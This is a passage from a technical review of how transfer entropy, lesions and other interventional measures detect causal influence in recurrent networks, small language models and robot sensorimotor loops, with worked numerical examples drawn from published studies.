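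Nearest-neighbour estimators measure the distance from each data point to its m-th closest neighbour instead of using fixed bins. Shorter distances indicate denser points, so the distances can be used to estimate entropy. Runge reports much less bias than with binning, but the analyst has to choose m. A small m gives low bias but high variance, and Runge recommends it for estimating the size of an influence. For testing whether a link exists, Runge considers low variance more important and prefers a larger m.

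Estimators of transfer entropy can disagree widely. *TENDE* (2025), which trains neural networks to estimate it, reports that Runge's Tigramite software consistently underestimated transfer entropy and gave values near zero.

### How much the settings matter

*On the Practical Estimation and Interpretation of Rényi Transfer Entropy* (Tabachová, Jizba and colleagues, 2026) tests a nearest-neighbour estimator on simulated systems. Rényi transfer entropy has a parameter α that sets how much weight rare events get. Values below 1 give them more weight than ordinary transfer entropy (α = 1) does, and values above 1 give them less.

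The data requirements depend heavily on α. For the entropy of normally distributed variables, the paper reports:

| α | Observations for a reliable estimate |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | 2,000 |
| 0.75 to 1 | More than 10,000 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | More than 100,000 |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 1,000,000 |

Accuracy also fell as the number of dimensions rose, though it remained reasonable below six. Transfer entropy needs one dimension for the target's next value and one for each past state. With one source state, staying below six dimensions allows only three past states of the target.

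In the first coupled system, the target's next value was 0.2 times its own last value plus 0.5 times the source's, with Gaussian noise of variance 0.25. With 100,000 steps, the estimates matched the theoretical 0.55 bits after the researchers subtracted the value for a shuffled source. When they added a second, independent source but left it out of the calculation, the estimate for the original link fell to about 0.47 bits. Conditioning on the second source restored the estimate to 0.55. The estimate for a weaker link fell from 0.13 to 0.05 bits in the same way. An unrecorded source can therefore distort the result even if it doesn't influence both the recorded source and the target, because it acts as extra noise in the target.

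The settings mattered most when Tabachová and colleagues reduced the noise variance to 0.0001, which made the target almost a fixed function of its own past and the source's. They accept an estimate only if none of the entropies used to calculate it is negative. They could not meet this condition with 3 or 50 neighbours. To meet it for all values of α, they needed up to 7,000 neighbours and several past source states, and the estimated transfer entropy fell as they increased both. They caution that increasing them further might drive the estimate to zero, and that the values reflect the estimator's sensitivity to its settings.

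The exact Gaussian formula still holds in this case because the noise isn't zero, although the paper treats it as inapplicable to such a nearly deterministic system. It gives a transfer entropy of about 5.65 bits at α = 1, however many past source states the analyst includes. A continuous variable has negative entropy when its values fall within a narrow enough range, and here the target's entropy given both pasts is about −4.6 bits. The condition that this entropy be at least zero limits the transfer entropy to about 1.1 bits, so the tuning moved the estimate away from the correct value.

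### When transfer entropy is infinite

In a system like this, transfer entropy rises by about one bit each time the standard deviation of the target's noise halves. With no noise, the case Bian and Bollt analyse, it is infinite. Many artificial recurrent networks have continuous units and no noise, so they can meet the theorem's conditions. A finite recording still gives a finite estimate, but the analyst's choice of bins or neighbours determines its size.

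Their simplest example has one source. X is uniform between 0 and 1, and the target's next value is the fractional part of d times X. As before, a larger d makes a rough reading of X less useful for predicting the target. If the analyst sorts both variables into L equal bins, and L is larger than d, the information they share is

log₂ L − log₂ d bits

| Number of bins L | d = 2 (bits) | d = 100 (bits) |
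|---|---|---|
| 300 | 7.2 | 1.6 |
| 600 | 8.2 | 2.6 |
| 1,200 | 9.2 | 3.6 |

Doubling the number of bins adds one bit to every value, without limit. The difference between the two systems stays at 5.6 bits, so an analyst can compare them as long as both use the same grid. To obtain transfer entropy, Bian and Bollt repeat this calculation for each present state of the target and average the results. Their formula for more general functions is a conjecture that fits their numerical tests but fails where a function squeezes nearby values together.

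Adding noise to the target also makes the values finite, but Bian and Bollt reject this because it doesn't distinguish the systems. With uniform noise of width 1/300, the shared information is 8.2 bits for both d = 2 and d = 100. That number is correct for an observer who knows X exactly and sees a noisy target. The grid instead describes an observer who can measure X only roughly, which is closer to the situation with real sensors. But the grid needs a lot of data. With 300 bins each for the source, the target and the target's next value, there are 27 million combinations, although a deterministic system occupies only some of them.

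### Resetting every state

Measuring the transition matrix of ten binary units directly requires resetting them to each of their 1,024 states. With 100 trials per state, that takes 102,400 resets. Twenty units have 1,048,576 states, which takes about 105 million resets at the same number of trials per state.

Even 100 trials per row are too few to estimate the row's 1,024 entries. If ten units took random values at every step, regardless of their present state, their effective information would be zero. The estimate would still be about 3.4 bits, because the trials for each row would produce fewer than 100 different next states, making the row look much more predictable than it is.

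If the units update independently given the last state, the experimenter needs only the probability that each unit will be 1 after each possible state. Ten units then require 10,240 probabilities instead of more than a million. The same 102,400 trials would give an estimate of about 0.07 bits for the random units.

Knowing the wiring further reduces the number of probabilities needed. If each unit has three direct causes, only eight settings of those causes matter for it, so ten units need 80 probabilities and 20 units need 160. The total then grows in proportion to the number of units instead of doubling with each added unit. Knowing the wiring doesn't reduce the total for a fully connected network.

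Interventional measures of a single link need the rows for only one target. If that target has three direct causes and they form eight settings, 100 trials per setting come to 800 trials. Causal strength also requires a recording that shows how often each setting normally occurs. Information flow requires the same recording, and the experimenter must also find out how the source behaves when the other causes are held fixed. Effective information needs neither, because it weights all settings equally.

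Measures of emergence computed from recordings do not require the full matrix. For ten birds, the uncorrected Ψ needs 11 mutual information values, one for the flock's large-scale feature and one for each bird. The corrections that Sas and colleagues propose add one redundancy term in the first stage, ten in the second and 45 in the third. Each term compares information from individual birds, so the analyst does not have to estimate probabilities for the joint state of the flock.

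### What interventions cost

Intervening can reduce the data needed when a source rarely changes. If X is 0 on one step in 1,000, a recording needs about 10,000 steps to include ten zeros. An experimenter who sets X to 0 in half the trials needs only 20.

Runge mentions two substitutes for direct intervention when an experimenter can't set a system's variables. One is to intervene in a mathematical model of the system, but the results are only as reliable as the model. The other is to extract causal effects, to some extent, from a recording that covers all the states the system can occupy.

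Interventions can also have side effects. Setting one variable may change another, as with the molecular angles that depend on the same atoms. A reset may leave unrecorded variables as they were, so one trial can affect the next. Running the trials in random order keeps this carryover between trials from looking like an effect of the setting.

Small nudges keep a network close to its usual states, whereas full resets can force it into states it never reaches by itself. But the effects of small nudges are harder to detect. Suppose Y rises by 1 when X rises by 1, and Y's noise has a standard deviation of 1. For the expected difference to be twice its standard error, an experimenter who raises X by 1 needs 8 trials with the change and 8 without it. Raising X by only 0.1 requires 800 of each. In a simulation, the experimenter can avoid the extra trials by running two copies from the same state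 with the same random numbers, so that the noise cancels out.

A nudge also shows only how the system responds near its present state. If Y depends on the square of X, a small change to X near X = 0 has almost no effect on Y, even though a large change would affect it.

For binary units, the smallest nudge flips a single unit. If a network of 20 units normally visits 50 states, testing those states and every single flip from them takes at most 1,050 starting states, compared with more than a million for the full matrix. Single flips would miss an influence that several units carry redundantly, such as three identical inputs to a majority unit. Flipping every pair as well adds at most 9,500 starting states, still under 2% of the full set. Flips from visited states are therefore a sensible first experiment for understanding how a network normally works, but describing everything its mechanism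 could do requires full resets.

The table below compares what each family needs to support a causal conclusion. The last column is a judgement based on the cases above.

| Family | Record | Set | Assume | Most common failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction: transfer entropy, directed information, Granger causality | Source, target and the target's other causes, for long enough to cover their combinations | Nothing | No hidden common driver, constant statistics, a suitable history length | A missing driver, or too little data for the history length |
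| Response: information flow, causal strength | The target's responses, and how often its causes normally take each value | The source, and the target's other direct causes for a direct effect | A complete list of direct causes, and no side effects from setting them | No way to set one variable without disturbing others |
| Transition matrix: effective information, integrated information | The next state after every reset | All units, in every combination | A complete state, no dependence on earlier states, and usually independent updates | Too many states to test, or results that depend on states the system never visits |

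## Tests on recurrent networks whose wiring is known

Artificial networks avoid most of the problems that limit these measures elsewhere, because researchers can record every unit without error, read every weight, put the network into any state and rerun it with the same random numbers. When a measure computed from recordings indicates an influence, they can check it against the weights, or silence the source unit and see what changes. In a living brain, they often can't tell a false link from a real one that nobody knew about.

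A connection can have a large weight but no effect, for example because other inputs already keep the receiving unit fully on. Even when the wiring is known, any test therefore needs a rule for which connections count as real influences, and the measured accuracy depends partly on that rule.

### Transfer entropy in evolved circuits

The exclusive-or examples prove that transfer entropy can miss or misattribute influence, but they don't show how often this happens in networks that do something useful. In *Can Transfer Entropy Infer Information Flow in Neuronal Circuits for Cognitive Processing?*, Tehrani-Saleh and Adami (2020) used simulated evolution to investigate this. Their circuits had 16 binary neurons joined by logic gates with two inputs and one output each.

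They evolved 100 populations for each of two tasks. In motion detection, a circuit compares two sensors at two successive moments to detect movement in one direction, movement in the other, or no movement. In sound localisation, it uses the delay between a sound's arrival at two ears to identify which of five angles the sound came from. After 10,000 generations, 98 populations had produced a perfect motion detector and 71 a perfect sound localiser.

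Tehrani-Saleh and Adami began by estimating the errors from the gates alone. With random, independent inputs, an exclusive-or gate hides 1 bit from transfer entropy, and an AND gate hides 0.19 bits, which is its synergy. They removed the gates one at a time to find which ones each circuit needed, then added up the errors for those gates:

| Average per circuit | Motion detection | Sound localisation |
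|---|---|---|
| Essential gates | 5.23 | 7.13 |
| Information that transfer entropy credits correctly (bits) | 3.31 | 3.95 |
| Information that it misjudges (bits) | 1.33 | 2.39 |

By this estimate, transfer entropy mismeasures 29% of the information in motion detectors and 38% in sound localisers. Its accuracy depends on the task because different tasks favour different gates.

They then tested the measure on recordings. Each circuit ran once on every possible input, which gave 64 snapshots of a motion detector and 20 of a sound localiser. They calculated the transfer entropy between every pair of neurons, using one past state of each neuron, and counted any value above zero as a link.

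To build the map of true influences, they traced which neurons fed each gate and which neurons that gate wrote to, ignoring gates whose output never changed. They also worked out each neuron's next state from a table of all 65,536 possible states of the circuit, which removed inputs that make no difference. Several gates can write to the same neuron, which fires if any of them is on. If one gate computes "X and Y" and another computes "X and not Y", the neuron fires whenever X is on, so Y has no influence on it even though Y feeds both gates.

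| Average per circuit | Motion detection | Sound localisation |
|---|---|---|
| Real links found | 6.8 | 10.1 |
| False alarms | 19.0 | 45.1 |
| Share of real links found (hit rate) | 73.1% | 78.7% |
| Share of absent links reported (false-alarm rate) | 7.7% | 18.5% |

Most neurons don't influence each other, so false alarms outnumber hits even though the false-alarm rates are much lower than the hit rates. Sixteen neurons form 256 ordered pairs, counting each neuron's possible link to itself. The rates imply that an average motion detector has about 9 real links and 247 absent ones. A hit rate of 73.1% on the real links gives about 7 hits, and a false-alarm rate of 7.7% on the absent ones gives 19 false alarms. About one in four reported links is real in motion detectors, and fewer than one in five in sound localisers.

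Some of the false links ran backwards, from a neuron to one that influenced it. Tehrani-Saleh and Adami explain that periodic signals can create these accidental correlations, and they attribute the missed links to gates that hide information by combining inputs. They add that longer recordings would only repeat the same data, because the circuits are deterministic and had already received every possible input. Using longer histories would remove some false links but miss more real ones.

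The recordings covered every input but at most 64 of the circuit's 65,536 states, while the influence map comes from all of them. Some of the missed links may therefore never operate during the task, like the influence between the copying pair that no recording can reveal. The test also used only pairwise transfer entropy, so we don't know from it how well conditional transfer entropy would have done.

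Accuracy also varied with the system in more recent work on larger simulated networks. *Regime-dependent reconstruction of structural connectivity* (2026) tested a version of transfer entropy designed for neuronal spikes on networks of simulated neurons. The number of inferred links depended on the threshold for counting a link, and the relation between the inferred and actual density of connections depended strongly on the average length of the neurons' axons. A threshold that gives the right density for one network may therefore give the wrong density for another.

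### Strong correlations and high frequencies

Recording every neuron doesn't prevent false links either. Fiete Lab's *The causal inference trap and digging out with far-out-of-equilibrium sampling* summarises a 2020 paper by Abhranil Das and Ila Fiete on strongly recurrent networks, whose neurons' activity is highly correlated. They found that inferring the connections in such networks typically yields too many. The errors arise when the fitted statistical model differs from the real dynamics, a mismatch that Das and Fiete regard as inevitable outside simulations.

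A small example shows why more data can't correct this kind of error. Suppose A takes independent values from a Gaussian distribution with variance 1. One step later, C takes the cube of A's value, plus noise. Two steps later, B takes the same cube. C has no effect on B. An analyst records all three without error and fits a linear model that predicts B from earlier values of A and C.

If C's noise has a variance of 6, C has a correlation of 0.85 with the cube of A, and C's coefficient in the linear model is 0.5. If the noise variance is 54, the correlation is 0.47 and the coefficient falls to 0.1. These values are for an infinitely long recording. A linear model can't represent the cube of A, so C partly substitutes for it, and a stronger correlation produces a larger false influence. If the model included the cube of A, C's coefficient would be zero.

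As a remedy, Das and Fiete propose pushing the network far from its usual activity with a simple suppressive input and recording shortly afterwards. This is an intervention, but it is much easier than stimulating neurons individually in many different patterns.

Wakhloo and Mizera (2026), in *Connectivity from activity in spiking neural networks*, recover connections without any intervention. Their method relies on neurons responding gradually to incoming spikes, which smooths the signal at every connection it crosses. A direct connection therefore produces a faster peak in the correlation between two neurons than an indirect path does.

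The same difference appears when the correlation is separated into frequencies. At high frequencies, the contribution of a direct connection falls in proportion to ω^(−p), where ω is the frequency, and the contribution of a path with two connections falls in proportion to ω^(−2p). For a standard model of a spiking neuron, p is 3/2. Raising the frequency tenfold then weakens the direct contribution about 32 times and the indirect one 1,000 times. At high enough frequencies, almost nothing but the direct connections remains:

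C_ij ≈ V_ij C_jj + C_ii V_ji*

C_ij is the correlation between the spikes of neurons i and j at a given frequency, and C_ii and C_jj are each neuron's correlation with itself at that frequency. V_ij is the effective connection from j to i, which combines the synapse's strength with neuron i's responsiveness. The star marks the complex conjugate, which corresponds to reversing time. Spikes take time to arrive, so a connection from j to i affects only spikes of i that follow spikes of j. A connection from i to j affects spikes of j that follow spikes of i, so the method can estimate both connections from one correlation.

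Wakhloo and Mizera tested the method on a simulated network of 800 excitatory and 200 inhibitory neurons, each with about 100 inputs from the others. They recorded only 200 of the 1,000 neurons, for 5.6 hours of simulated time. The estimated connection strengths had a correlation with the true ones of 0.86 for excitatory connections and 0.99 for inhibitory ones. The inhibitory synapses were on average four times as strong, which probably made them easier to distinguish from noise.

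These are impressive results for a recording that left out four-fifths of the network. But a correlation between estimated and true strengths doesn't measure how many false links the method would report. The 200 neurons form 39,800 ordered pairs, and only about a tenth of those pairs are connected. At a threshold with a 5% false-alarm rate, the method would report about 1,800 false links and at most 4,000 real ones.

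The method also reduces the problem of unrecorded common input. Both receiving neurons respond gradually to this input, so its effect on their correlation falls with frequency as fast as that of a two-connection path and disappears at high frequencies. This depends on the neurons smoothing their input. In the earlier example, where outside bits reached X after one step and Y after two, the units repeated the bits instantly and exactly, so high frequencies would not separate common input from direct influence.

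Wakhloo and Mizera's proof assumes a stationary, asynchronous state, in which the population's overall activity has steady statistics and the neurons don't fire in large coordinated waves. Different inputs can make the same network produce coordinated activity, and the proof doesn't cover recordings of that activity.

The two results therefore don't conflict. Das and Fiete warn about strong correlations, while Wakhloo and Mizera assume a state in which the correlation between two neurons is weak and shrinks as the network grows. Wakhloo and Mizera's equation also holds for a wide range of neuron models, so an analyst doesn't have to know exactly how the neurons work. This removes much of the mismatch that worried Das and Fiete. Their warning still applies to strongly coordinated networks. Wakhloo and Mizera expect their method to work there too if the coordinated activity is slow enough,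 but they call this speculation.

### Transfer entropy and disturbed weights

Finding the right connections doesn't show which of them a network relies on. Hintze and Adami (2022), in *Neuroevolution gives rise to more focused information transfer compared to backpropagation*, compared transfer entropy with the effects of interventions in the same networks. Each network had 16 recurrent units and learned to classify blocks by size, brightness and position from a short sequence of images. Hintze and Adami trained 50 networks with backpropagation, which adjusts all the weights together to reduce errors, and evolved 50 by random mutation and selection. All 100 classified every block correctly.

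Hintze and Adami measured how much a network relied on a connection by adding random noise to the connection's weight at every step and recording how much performance fell as the noise increased. They found no correlation between this loss and the transfer entropy between the two connected units. The information might have been spread over groups of units, so they repeated the test with groups of 2 to 15 sources and one target. They found no correlation for any group size with either training method.

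This result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to find a network's important connections from its activity, but the two measures might disagree partly because transfer entropy concerns the target unit's next state, while the loss concerns the final classification. Disturbing a weight could change the target a great deal without changing any answer. Comparing transfer entropy with the target's own response to the disturbance would have tested more directly whether transfer entropy reflects causal influence.

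The estimates were also rough. Hintze and Adami reduced each unit's activity to whether it was above or below its median, which discards any influence of smaller changes. The task has 24 input sequences of four steps each, so a network provides fewer than 100 distinct transitions, far too few for the 131,072 combinations of states possible with 15 source units. The tests on large groups therefore add little to the result for single connections.

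### Lesions one at a time and in combination

The effect of silencing a unit can depend on what else is missing from the network, even though silencing seems a more direct way to find out what the unit contributes. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, lesioned every unit and connection of a 19-unit network that plays the arcade game Space Invaders. The network, produced by an evolutionary algorithm, scored 337 on average, compared with 148 for random moves and 1,652 for human players.

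When Fakhar and Hilgetag made one lesion at a time, silencing either of two input units did the most damage. Silencing unit 0 had almost no effect, although it removes the unit's connection to itself and ten others. Removing only the self-connection did more harm than silencing the whole unit, and it lowered the score more than removing any other single connection.

Unit 0 is the output unit that makes the agent do nothing. Input unit −4 excites it, and its connection to itself inhibits it. Without the self-connection, unit 0 becomes more active than the other output units, and the agent freezes. Cutting the connection from unit −4 as well keeps unit 0's activity low and restores the score. Neuroscientists have seen similar effects in cats and people, where a second brain lesion partly reverses the impairment caused by an earlier one.

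To take combinations into account, Fakhar and Hilgetag used the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a group's earnings fairly among its members. A unit's Shapley value is the average change in the score when it is restored, if all the units start out lesioned and are restored one at a time in random order. Nineteen units have 524,288 possible combinations of lesions, so Fakhar and Hilgetag sampled 1,000 orders instead of testing every combination.

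A simplified version of the circuit around unit 0 shows how this works. Let the score be 1 if the agent plays and 0 if it freezes:

| Self-connection of unit 0 | Connection from unit −4 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | Intact | 1 |
| Cut | Intact | 0 |
| Intact | Cut | 1 |
| Cut | Cut | 1 |

Restoring the self-connection before the connection from unit −4 changes nothing, and restoring it afterwards raises the score from 0 to 1, so its Shapley value is 0.5. Restoring the connection from unit −4 lowers the score by 1 if it comes first and changes nothing if it comes second, so its Shapley value is −0.5. Cutting only that connection in the intact circuit has no effect, so single lesions would miss its harmful role. In the real network, the Shapley values of the two connections also had these signs.

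Unit 0 had the highest Shapley value, and Fakhar and Hilgetag conclude that single lesions give biased results. That seems too strong, because the Shapley value averages over networks that have lost, on average, about half their parts. Silencing unit 0 in the intact network does no harm. The single lesion is therefore the result needed for removing unnecessary units, although lesioning units in combination reveals more about the mechanism. This resembles the earlier choice between weighting a system's states by how often they occur and weighting them all equally.

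Fakhar and Hilgetag also measured how much each single lesion changed the correlations among the units' activity. The lesions that changed these correlations most also tended to lower the score most, but the changes had no relation to the Shapley values. An analyst who finds that changes in activity match the effects of single lesions can therefore be wrongly confident of having found all the important parts.

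They were following up an earlier experiment in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording switched off every transistor in a simulated microprocessor, one at a time. Some of these lesions prevented particular video games from starting. Each transistor carried out a simple operation that was not specific to any game, so the lesions did not show that the transistors were specialised for those games.

### A nearly silent unit

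*Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* (Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues, 2024) tests the common assumption that the most active units in a task contribute most to it. The test used an echo state network, a recurrent network in which training adjusts only the weights to the output and the internal connections keep their random starting weights. The network had 36 internal units and learned to continue a chaotic time series. The researchers lesioned many combinations of units and calculated a Shapley value for every unit at each time step, so that the units' values added up to the output.

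Unit 32 was almost silent, with activity between −0.0003 and 0.007, but it contributed a lot to the output. Output weights explain part of this mismatch, because a unit that never goes above 0.005 can contribute as much as a unit that reaches 1 if its output weight is 200 times as large. In Fakhar and colleagues' network, the unit with the largest output weight had a small range of activity and a large range of contributions, while the unit with the smallest weight showed the reverse. The pattern held in 50 repetitions with different random starting points.

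Three units had very similar activity, but the contribution rose and fell with the activity in one, moved in the opposite direction in another, and was unrelated to it in the third. Scale can't fully explain these differences, because multiplying a unit's activity by a constant doesn't change the shape of the signal. Lesioning a unit also changes what the other units do, and those changes count towards the lesioned unit's contribution.

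These results are a good reason not to judge a unit's importance by how active it is, but they aren't direct evidence against transfer entropy, which doesn't change when a signal is multiplied by a constant. The limitation of transfer entropy between internal units here is that it doesn't account for the output weights.

Another way to divide the network's output among its units is to multiply each unit's activity by its output weight. Like the Shapley values, these products add up to the output. They credit a unit only with what it passes directly to the output, whereas the Shapley values also include its effects through other units. A researcher who knows every weight and has tested many combinations of lesions must still choose between these two ways of dividing the credit.

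### Using recordings to choose the lesions

Testing every combination of lesions quickly becomes impossible, since a network of 150 units has about 14 billion groups of six. More recent studies have used activity and weights to choose a few units to lesion. Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, trained recurrent networks on random inputs to imitate systems that jump at random between hidden states.

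In a 150-unit network that imitated a system with two states, activity stayed in one region for a while, crossed quickly to another, and later returned. Torre and colleagues found six units that switched on as a crossing began, three for each direction. The weights showed that each group excited its own members and inhibited the other. Two larger populations of units accumulated the random input and drove these groups. This suggested that the six units, which they call "kick neurons", trigger the crossings.

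To test the kick neurons' role, the researchers ran the network repeatedly from the same starting points with the same random inputs. The network's activity stayed in its current region when they silenced the kick neurons, and crossed and overshot the other region when they doubled the kick neurons' activity. Interfering with control units outside the two larger populations didn't stop the crossings. The evidence is convincing because the researchers predicted the kick neurons' role before silencing them, and because both silencing them and doubling their activity had the expected effects.

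Cutting off the random input to the larger populations also stopped the crossings. The lesions therefore show that the kick neurons are necessary for crossings, but a crossing starts when random input builds up elsewhere in the network.

The result of a lesion also depends on which of a unit's effects it removes. *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* (2026) studied a network that has to stop at the right place on a track. For each unit in turn, the researchers set its signals to the other recurrent units to zero but kept its connection to the output layer, then measured how far the most likely stopping place moved. Silencing the unit completely would have mixed its influence on the rest of the network with its direct effect on the output. The partial lesion resembles the cut used to measure causal strength. The researchers also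 fixed the inputs in advance so that a change in behaviour couldn't alter later inputs.

In experiments on living tissue, researchers can record or stimulate only some neurons at a time. *Recovering Sparse Neural Connectivity from Partial Measurements* (2026) estimates a recurrent network's weights by combining sessions that each record one subset of neurons and stimulate another. It starts from the covariances between neurons and refines the estimates with Granger causality. If each session recorded a random half of the neurons, any two neurons would be recorded together in about a quarter of the sessions, and after 20 sessions only 0.3% of pairs would never have been recorded together.

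### Whether interventions give a single answer

Two interventions on the same units can lead to opposite conclusions, as Yavuz (2026) showed with small language models in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* These models are not recurrent networks, but the same problem can arise in any network whose units a researcher can overwrite.

In one experiment, a model chose between two cities as the capital of a country. Yavuz set 12 selected neurons to zero, which reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%. Setting 12 random neurons to zero had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' values with those from questions about other countries hardly changed the preference, even though the first two results would normally count as good evidence that these neurons help the model recall capitals.

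The neurons had nearly the same values for every question. The model needed this constant signal, but there was no evidence that it carried information about any particular capital. The two interventions differ in the same way as some of the measures described earlier. Setting the neurons to zero shows that the model responds to them, but it gives them values they don't normally take. Replacing their values with others from their usual range is close to the intervention that defines causal strength, which is almost zero for a source that hardly varies. Torre and colleagues' lesions don't introduce unusual values, because their kick neurons are normally at zero while activity stays in one region.

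Yavuz also asked whether different groups of neurons could produce the same effect. The models answered two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*, where the intermediate answer is Simba and the final answer is Scar. Yavuz copied the values of 12 neurons from a run in which the model named the main character into a run with the full question. Across three models, this made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases.

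Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. A few neurons were usually enough to change the answer. In 17 of the 28 cases, two groups with no neurons in common could each change it alone. A researcher who found only one of these groups could easily mistake it for the model's only mechanism.

Such alternatives were more common when the right answer had only a small lead. Suppose each of six neurons can reduce that lead by 1 point. If the lead is 2.5, any three neurons change the answer, so two separate groups of three work equally well. If the lead is 3.5, changing the answer takes four neurons, and any two groups of four share at least two. In Yavuz's data, separate groups worked in 13 of the 15 cases with a small lead and 4 of the 13 with a large one, although Yavuz chose the cutoff between small and large leads after seeing some of the results.

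The question of which neurons are responsible for a behaviour may have several correct answers, even though an intervention has a single effect once a researcher has specified which units to change, what values to give them and what to measure. Yavuz cites Méloux and colleagues, who found in 2025 that several circuits can account for the same behaviour in small networks trained on simple tasks.

Yavuz's own experiments are small, with at most 11 two-step questions per model. The method for choosing the 12 neurons also favours those that affect the answer individually, so it could miss groups that work only in combination. Even so, the control with values from other questions takes little computation and can reveal an error that a control with random neurons doesn't, so it would be useful in lesion studies of recurrent networks.

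## Measuring influence in robots' sensor and motor streams

When a network controls a robot, its output affects its later input. A command turns a wheel, the robot moves, and its camera image changes. This cycle is called the sensorimotor loop, and part of it runs through things the robot can't record.

Ay and Zahedi (2014), in *On the Causal Structure of the Sensorimotor Loop*, draw the loop as a causal graph with four nodes at each time step:

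| Node | What it contains | Direct causes | Can the robot record it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| World, W | The robot's body and surroundings | The previous world state and motor command | No |
| Sensors, S | The sensor readings | The present world state | Yes |
| Controller, C | The controller's internal state | Its own previous state and the present readings | Yes |
| Motors, A | The command sent to the motors | The present controller state | Yes |

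The body counts as part of the world because S and A are only signals, such as a camera's pixel values and a number sent to a motor (Zahedi and Ay, *Quantifying Morphological Computation*, 2013). If a wheel slips, the robot's log still contains the command to turn it. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018) notes that a realistic robot has access only to the signal it sent, not to the physical action that followed. The paper also adds an arrow from the last command to the controller's memory, because the command helps the robot infer the state of its surroundings.

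### Prediction through the world

The graph has no arrow from one sensor reading to the next. Successive readings are correlated because the world persists between them, whether or not the robot acts.

Suppose a robot can't move and only senses a lamp. At each step, the lamp keeps its state with probability 0.95, and the sensor's reading of that state is wrong 10% of the time. Successive readings share 0.25 bits of information. If the controller stores the previous reading, the transfer entropy from the controller to the sensor is 0.05 bits with one step of history, although nothing in the controller can affect the lamp. The stored reading improves the forecast because it is a second noisy measurement of the lamp, as with two units that register the same persistent input.

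In this example, a history of two readings would bring the value to zero. But Ay and Zahedi show that even the full recorded history may not be enough for a robot that only observes, because its controller may hold information about the world from before the recording began.

The same mistake can occur in the other direction. A robot without sensors might repeat the commands 0, 0, 1, 1 in a world that always holds a trace of the previous command. One step of command history is again too short to predict the next command, so the transfer entropy from the world to the commands is 1 bit, although the world cannot influence them.

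### Effects a robot can compute from its own data

To measure the effect of its commands, a robot must account for a common driver, the past state of the world. That state affects the next sensor reading directly and affects the command through the sensors and controller. Ay and Zahedi prove that the robot can still calculate the effect of a command without recording that state.

Let h be everything that happened up to now, c the controller state, a the command, w′ the next world state and s′ the next sensor reading. If someone sets the command to a, the probability of the rest is

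p(h,c,w′,s′|do(a)) = p(h) p(c|h) p(w′|h,a) p(s′|w′)

In normal running the product has one more factor, p(a|c), which is the probability that the controller issues that command. Setting the command removes this factor, so the interventional probability is the recorded one divided by p(a|c). Summing over h and w′, which the robot can't record, leaves

p(c,s′|do(a)) = p(c,a,s′) / p(a|c) = p(s′|c,a) p(c)

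Summing over the controller states then gives the effect of the action:

p(s′|do(a)) = Σ p(s′|c,a) p(c)

This is a back-door adjustment in which the controller state is the variable to adjust for. Suppose a robot's camera tells it whether there is an obstacle ahead, and a bump sensor registers collisions:

| Controller state | Share of steps | Bumps after braking | Bumps after driving on |
|---|---|---|---|
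| Obstacle seen | 20% | 30% | 90% |
| Path clear | 80% | 2% | 5% |

The robot brakes 90% of the time when it sees an obstacle and 10% of the time when the path is clear. In its log, a bump follows 21% of braking commands but only 7% of commands to drive on, which makes braking appear to cause collisions. The formula gives a bump probability of 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.02, or 7.6%, for braking and 22% for driving on.

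The robot can also calculate the effect of its own controller state, because that state reaches the next reading only through the command:

p(s′|do(c)) = Σ p(a|c) p(s′|do(a)), summed over the commands a

In the log, a bump follows 36% of the steps on which the robot sees an obstacle and 5% of the others. If someone put the controller into the "obstacle seen" state regardless of what lay ahead, the robot would brake more often, and a bump would follow 9% of the time, compared with 21% for "path clear". The robot can compute the information flow from its controller to its sensors using these probabilities alone. Ay and Zahedi call this virtual intervention. It leaves the robot undisturbed, but they say it is unclear whether the result describes how information flows during normal operation.

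The formula divides by p(a|c), so every command must sometimes occur in every controller state. If the robot always braked for obstacles, its log would contain no case of driving on towards one, and more data would not supply the missing 90%. The recorded controller state must also include everything that determines the command. If a human operator sometimes took over after seeing an obstacle that the camera had missed, the obstacle would again affect both the command and the bump sensor.

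### Random commands as interventions

Choosing commands at random solves both problems. Each command then occurs in every controller state, and nothing in the robot or its surroundings influences the choice. In the graph, this removes the arrow from the controller to the motors, as do(a) does. The controller state is then independent of the command, so p(s′|do(a)) equals p(s′|a), and the robot can estimate the effect of braking directly from its counts.

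Random commands also change what the robot encounters. A robot that drives at random may meet obstacles on 40% of steps instead of 20%, which changes the average effect of braking. Mixing a few random commands into normal behaviour keeps the situations closer to the usual ones. Suppose the robot always brakes for obstacles, except on the 5% of steps when a coin flip chooses the command. It then drives on towards an obstacle on 0.5% of steps, or about once every 20 seconds at ten steps per second. The formula can then fill in the missing entry if the controller state is known on each step, though the robot will sometimes collide.

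### Transfer entropy on physical robots

Lungarella and Sporns (2006), in *Mapping Information Flow in Sensorimotor Networks*, calculated transfer entropy for two physical robots and one simulated one. The first was a small humanoid with a camera in its movable head. It followed a red ball attached to its arm, and the arm moved to a random position every ten steps. The data came from five runs of 1,000 steps each (about 100 seconds per run). They compared each of the camera image's 4,235 pixels with the size of the head's movements.

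Transfer entropy was present in both directions at a delay of one step. To test whether it depended on the sensorimotor loop, Lungarella and Sporns replaced the live motor commands with a recording of earlier ones, so the commands no longer responded to the camera. Transfer entropy then fell sharply or disappeared. Some remained from the head to the camera because moving the head still shifted the view. With feedback from the camera removed, this remaining transfer entropy is stronger evidence that head movement influenced the camera input.

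They also varied how often the ball jumped:

| Steps between jumps | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak transfer entropy from camera to head (bits) | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.05 |

When the ball stayed still, the researchers measured no significant transfer entropy. The program that turned the head towards the ball did not change, so transfer entropy measured how much the robot used the connection rather than how strongly the head would respond if the ball jumped.

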